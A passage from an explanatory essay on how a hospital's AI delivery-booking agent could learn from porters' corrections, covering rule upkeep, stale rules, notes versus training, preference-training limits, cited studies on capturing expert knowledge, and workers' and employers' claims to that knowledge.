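Kirchdorfer and colleagues point out that searching the rules by their wording cannot reliably tell one subsidiary's rules from another's, so they label each rule with its organisational unit and process, and filter by those labels before searching. The hospital group's software could label each rule with its site automatically, and apply it only there until someone at another site confirms it. This protects the second hospital's ambulances, but that hospital may then learn about its own tanker only after the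 tanker has caused a problem. The agent can reduce that risk by asking the other porters whether anything ever blocks their turning space.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' design, software drafts each change for staff to approve, and it can propose a new rule when, for example, the same problem has been corrected repeatedly. Each department is responsible for the rules it understands, so purchasing might maintain the rules for invoice matching and finance those for payments. At the hospital, the purchasing manager who set up the agent cannot judge whether a trailer has room to turn, but the porters' supervisor can.

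Reviewing corrections takes time, and people tend to drop this kind of upkeep when they are busy. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes how company directories of who knows what go stale because people stop updating them as workloads rise. If a tanker comes on one working morning in ten, a two-week queue for approval exposes the hospital to about one more blocked delivery. The hospital could avoid most of the delay by letting cautious rules take effect at once. For example, a mistaken rule to send a short truck wastes £40 each time until the supervisor reviews it. A rule that sends trailers to a different entrance should wait for her approval.

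### Rules that outlive their reason

Next year the gas supplier may move the oxygen tank to the other side of the yard. The agent would keep sending short trucks, and the log would show that they all arrived without trouble. Because the agent would never try a longer truck, it would not discover that the rule was no longer needed, and nobody would complain about an extra £40.

Recording the reason for such a rule would help people spot it, and reviewing the rule on a set date would reveal some of the changes that nobody connects with it. The supervisor could also allow an occasional long trailer of paper towels on a tanker morning, with a porter watching.

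The person who supplied the rule may be the best one to notice that it is out of date, if he knows the agent is still using it. One participant in the experiment by Song and colleagues asked to be notified whenever someone used their contribution, so that they could correct old information. Participants deciding whether to share with AI also cared more about being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw what they had shared. They rated its effect on their willingness to share at 6.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.26 among those sharing with human professionals.

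### Notes the agent reads, or training that changes it

The hospital could keep the tanker rule in a note, a skill file or a memory that the agent reads while it works. Or it could train the model on the porters' corrections, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a correction from material the agent reads into the model's weights.

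Their example comes from customer support. A worker replaces the assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs both replies, and a quality team approves the worker's version as a model answer that the assistant can look up later. The two replies also form a training example, in which the second is better than the first. The company uses many such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, and later builds the adapter into the next assistant. At each stage it becomes harder to tell what the worker contributed and to take it out:

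| Where the correction is | Can anyone trace it to the worker? | Can anyone remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry or copied note | Usually, if the copies carry a name | Yes, if someone knows where all the copies are |
| Summary, memory or skill made from several notes | Sometimes, but it may mix several people's knowledge | Harder once the sources are mixed |
| Trained model or adapter | Only roughly, using outside records of the training | Not on its own, without retraining or a reliable way to make the model unlearn it |
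| Later model built from the trained one | Hardly, unless someone recorded the whole chain | Deleting the original may have no effect |

Ekelhart and colleagues drew these general tendencies from existing research and did not measure them, but the tendencies affect what a company can delete. A company may promise to delete its logs after 90 days, but if it trained a model on them in the second week, deleting the logs does not remove what the model learned. An adapter can only be deleted whole, so if the hospital had trained one on 300 corrections, it could not remove the tanker rule without losing the other 299 or training the adapter again. Methods for making a model unlearn something can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to check that they worked.

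A trained model doesn't need to search for a rule, so it can't miss one the way the agent missed the cost centre. It can also learn patterns that nobody has managed to put into words, such as how to calm an angry customer. But the tanker rule is short, local and likely to change, so a note suits it better than training. A check in the booking system would cover cases where the agent doesn't read the note.

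### Why general preference training does not help

Developers already train models on human judgements. In general preference training, they show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a score r to the choices so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the model to produce answers that score highly. This works well for widely shared preferences, such as wanting clear answers and safe advice.

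The people who make these choices have never seen the hospital's dock. Shown a long trailer in a free slot and a dearer short truck in the same slot, they would sensibly choose the trailer. Suppose one of 200 such comparisons came from a porter who knew about the tanker, and only he chose the truck. The best fit would put the trailer ahead by

ln(199) ≈ 5.3

and the porter's choice would look like a slip. More raters would only make the model surer. The raters' judgement isn't at fault, because most of them would choose the truck too if the request mentioned an oxygen hose across the yard. They lack the same fact as the agent.

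Training on local corrections avoids part of this problem, since the people who make them know the site. But if the hospital pooled its corrections with those of 50 others without site names, the same averaging would happen.

### Learning from what experts do

The best evidence that software can spread workers' knowledge comes from customer support. Ekelhart and colleagues summarise a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who followed the introduction of an AI assistant among more than 5,000 support workers. A model had learned from the conversations of the most successful workers, so nobody had to interview them or persuade them to write a manual. The assistant passed on their ways of handling customers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

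Support work suits this method unusually well because the conversation contains both the customer's problem and the worker's answer. The model therefore has nearly everything the worker had. It may not have the porter's best information, which comes through a window or over the phone.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge drawn directly from behaviour with knowledge that experts had stated. The examples came from online maths lessons in which a young pupil had just made a mistake. Each paired a novice tutor's reply with the one an expert would have given, much like an agent's plan and a porter's correction. GPT-4o read 320 examples and wrote guidance on how experts respond. Earlier researchers had based their guidance on interviews with four expert tutors.

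Cho and colleagues then gave different guidance to groups of 85 to 99 people who had never tutored maths, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care, and the researchers compared the average with the experts' score:

| Guidance the novices received | Experts' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
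| From GPT-4o without the examples | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o with the examples, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From GPT-4o with the examples, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance, which software can produce in minutes, scored about as well as the experts and clearly better than novices with guidance from the interviews. This result gives a firm a reason to keep the original plan next to the correction, so that a model can compare the two.

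The result is weaker evidence that the model found something the experts could not say. The improvement over the interview guidance was clear for care but not for usefulness. The model's guidance had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement. The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but as one of ten options under a broader step. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps, as in the experts' version, its advantage disappeared, so some of the difference may come from how clearly the guidance was set out. The main scores also came from the same model that wrote the guidance, although experienced tutors rated a sample of replies as a check.

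At the hospital, a model that compared several hundred bookings with the porters' changes would probably find that they sometimes switch to short trucks. It could connect the switches with the tanker only if it also had the gate log. It would learn much more from recordings of the porters' phone calls, because porters explain their changes to carriers' clerks. But among Song and colleagues' participants who agreed to let AI reuse their material, 65% released their conversations and 87% released their finished work. The difference could be due to chance in a group of 23, but the participants gave plausible reasons for withholding conversations. Conversations contain private remarks about colleagues, and people worry about how they will sound out of context.

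### What workers stand to lose

In the customer-support study, the workers who supplied the knowledge gained less from the assistant than the novices who received it. Cullen and colleagues found that workers withhold expertise from AI training, which suggests that they take this difference into account. Ekelhart and colleagues mention a programme at Meta that records employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents, and Song and colleagues report that it caused a backlash among staff.

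Worries about jobs were only one reason for reluctance in Song and colleagues' experiment. Participants sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07 out of 7) than those sharing with people (3.10). Five of the 30 sharing with AI mentioned being replaced, compared with one of the 31 sharing with people. Yet few refused altogether, and some were glad to contribute to a tool that had helped them. Credit also mattered more to those sharing with AI (6.07 compared with 4.97). But some participants wanted their names on their contributions and others wanted to stay anonymous, so a hospital should ask each porter whether he wants to be named.

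Monitoring does not always make people share less. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers in which close supervision reduced knowledge sharing by damaging relations with superiors. In another study he cites, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter misconduct made no significant difference. He proposes letting each worker keep a personal store of knowledge that colleagues' agents can query with permission. This would give workers more control, but he has built only a prototype and has not measured its benefits. It would also be a problem on the dock if agents could not look up the rule about oxygen whenever a porter's device was switched off.

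Workers in Cullen and colleagues' survey preferred a policy that gives each worker ownership of his own data. In the researchers' economic model, this policy stops workers from withholding knowledge but may leave all of them worse off, because each worker's data strengthens the firm's position against the others. Suppose six porters know about the tanker and the hospital needs to hear it from only one. Each has a reason to sell before the others do, so the price falls towards nothing. If they owned the knowledge together, the hospital would have to bargain with all six. In the model, collective ownership gives the best result for everyone, because workers reveal what they know and share the gains. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the model doesn't specify who would negotiate for the porters or how they would divide the money.

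### Who decides once the knowledge is on record

Recording a rule can also change who makes decisions. Hayek wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot" because nobody else had his knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to that argument when AI can record such knowledge and send it to headquarters.

In their model, a firm has N similar sites, and each local manager decides how much effort to put into learning about his own. If only he can hold that knowledge, the firm does best when he controls the site, because control gives him a reason to learn and headquarters could do nothing useful with the site anyway. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can coordinate the sites. Central control is then certain to produce more if

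λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

where λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of local effort, K is the number of sites headquarters can keep track of at once, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a local manager could produce without headquarters. With ten sites and an α of 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort about 2.5 times if headquarters can follow five sites, but only about 1.24 times if it can follow all ten. AI therefore favours the centre twice, by making local knowledge movable and by raising K.

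Firms did this long before language models. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," co-founder Debbi Fields said. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing share of US retail sales that goes to a few large chains. That trend began decades ago and has many causes, so it is weak evidence about AI.

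Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against central control. People still do better with rare cases and with what they can see or feel on the spot, local decisions are faster when conditions change suddenly, and the law may require a human to decide. Headquarters can also share its knowledge with local workers. If the porters could see which clinics were short of trucks, they could make some decisions that only the agent can make now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to grow where sites depend heavily on each other.

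A German logistics company shows how this can happen even when workers have strong legal protection. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied the firm, which has more than 10,000 employees, as it introduced software that analyses movement in warehouses. Workers wore sensors for two weeks, and the software worked out how far they walked, how often they bent down and where they had to wait. Although the software was not a language model, managers wanted it for a similar reason. They had been relying on gut feeling and hoped to find out how the work was really done.

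In Germany, a firm needs approval from its works council, the employees' elected representatives, for any technology that could monitor performance. After trials at four sites, the council and managers agreed that taking part would be voluntary, the data would be anonymous, and nobody would measure breaks or individual performance. Managers also promised not to cut jobs.

The engineers needed the workers' help to set up the measurement. They surveyed workers about machine faults, waiting times and awkward workstations, and visited the floor to see the process before placing any sensors. Engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurement sometimes spoiled the data by leaving their sensors off, removing the fixed ones or deliberately working slowly. Some workers called themselves "lab rats" and took part mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders.

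Once the engineers had the data, they and local managers went through the charts and decided where to put shelves and packing machines without further involving the workers. The firm held no workshops where workers could discuss the findings. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that knowledge moved to the centre even though managers had not set out to monitor anyone. They studied one case and formally interviewed only managers, engineers and data scientists, so the workers' side comes from two days of observation and informal conversations. The changes may still have helped workers, since some aimed to reduce bending and overhead work.

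The engineers' charts will go out of date, and if workers are left out of the feedback loop, the people who would notice first have no regular way to say so. Workers may also stop learning things that nobody asks them about. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI weakens people's incentive to learn, so society's general knowledge shrinks. Porters who no longer make bookings already get less practice, and they would have even less reason to work out why a new tanker causes trouble if nobody asked them about it.

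### Two fair claims

The hospital has a good claim to the tanker rule. It paid the porters while they learned it, and patients will still depend on it after those porters retire. Ekelhart and colleagues add that an employer pays for the systems, has to protect confidential information and has an interest in knowing how its processes work. Workers also learn much of what they know from colleagues and customers, so they cannot claim all of it as their own.

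The porter has a good claim too. Workers have always taken their judgement with them when they left, in their heads and in their own notes. But a porter who has spent years teaching an assistant how to get a late slot out of a difficult carrier loses that assistant on his last day, while the hospital goes on using it. European data-protection law gives him little help, because its right to take data elsewhere covers personal data that he provided but not what a system has inferred from it.

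The two claims conflict less if the hospital can separate what each side needs. The porter could use his way of handling carriers anywhere, but he would have no use for the tanker rule at another hospital. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest storing a general lesson apart from the case it came from, which would let the porter take the lesson without the hospital's details. Nobody yet knows whether software can do this reliably. The researchers also recommend recording, as it happens, who supplied each item, for what purpose and what the firm has made from it, because reconstructing this later is much harder.

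Some protections workers ask for cannot apply to every correction. A porter who leaves should be able to remove his name and call recordings, but not the fact that an oxygen hose blocks the yard. The hospital can promise not to use corrections to judge performance or cut jobs, and it can pay porters for the time they spend explaining their corrections. The German agreement covered monitoring and anonymity but gave workers no part in the analysis, so the hospital's agreement should also give porters a say in which rules the agent follows and when to drop them.
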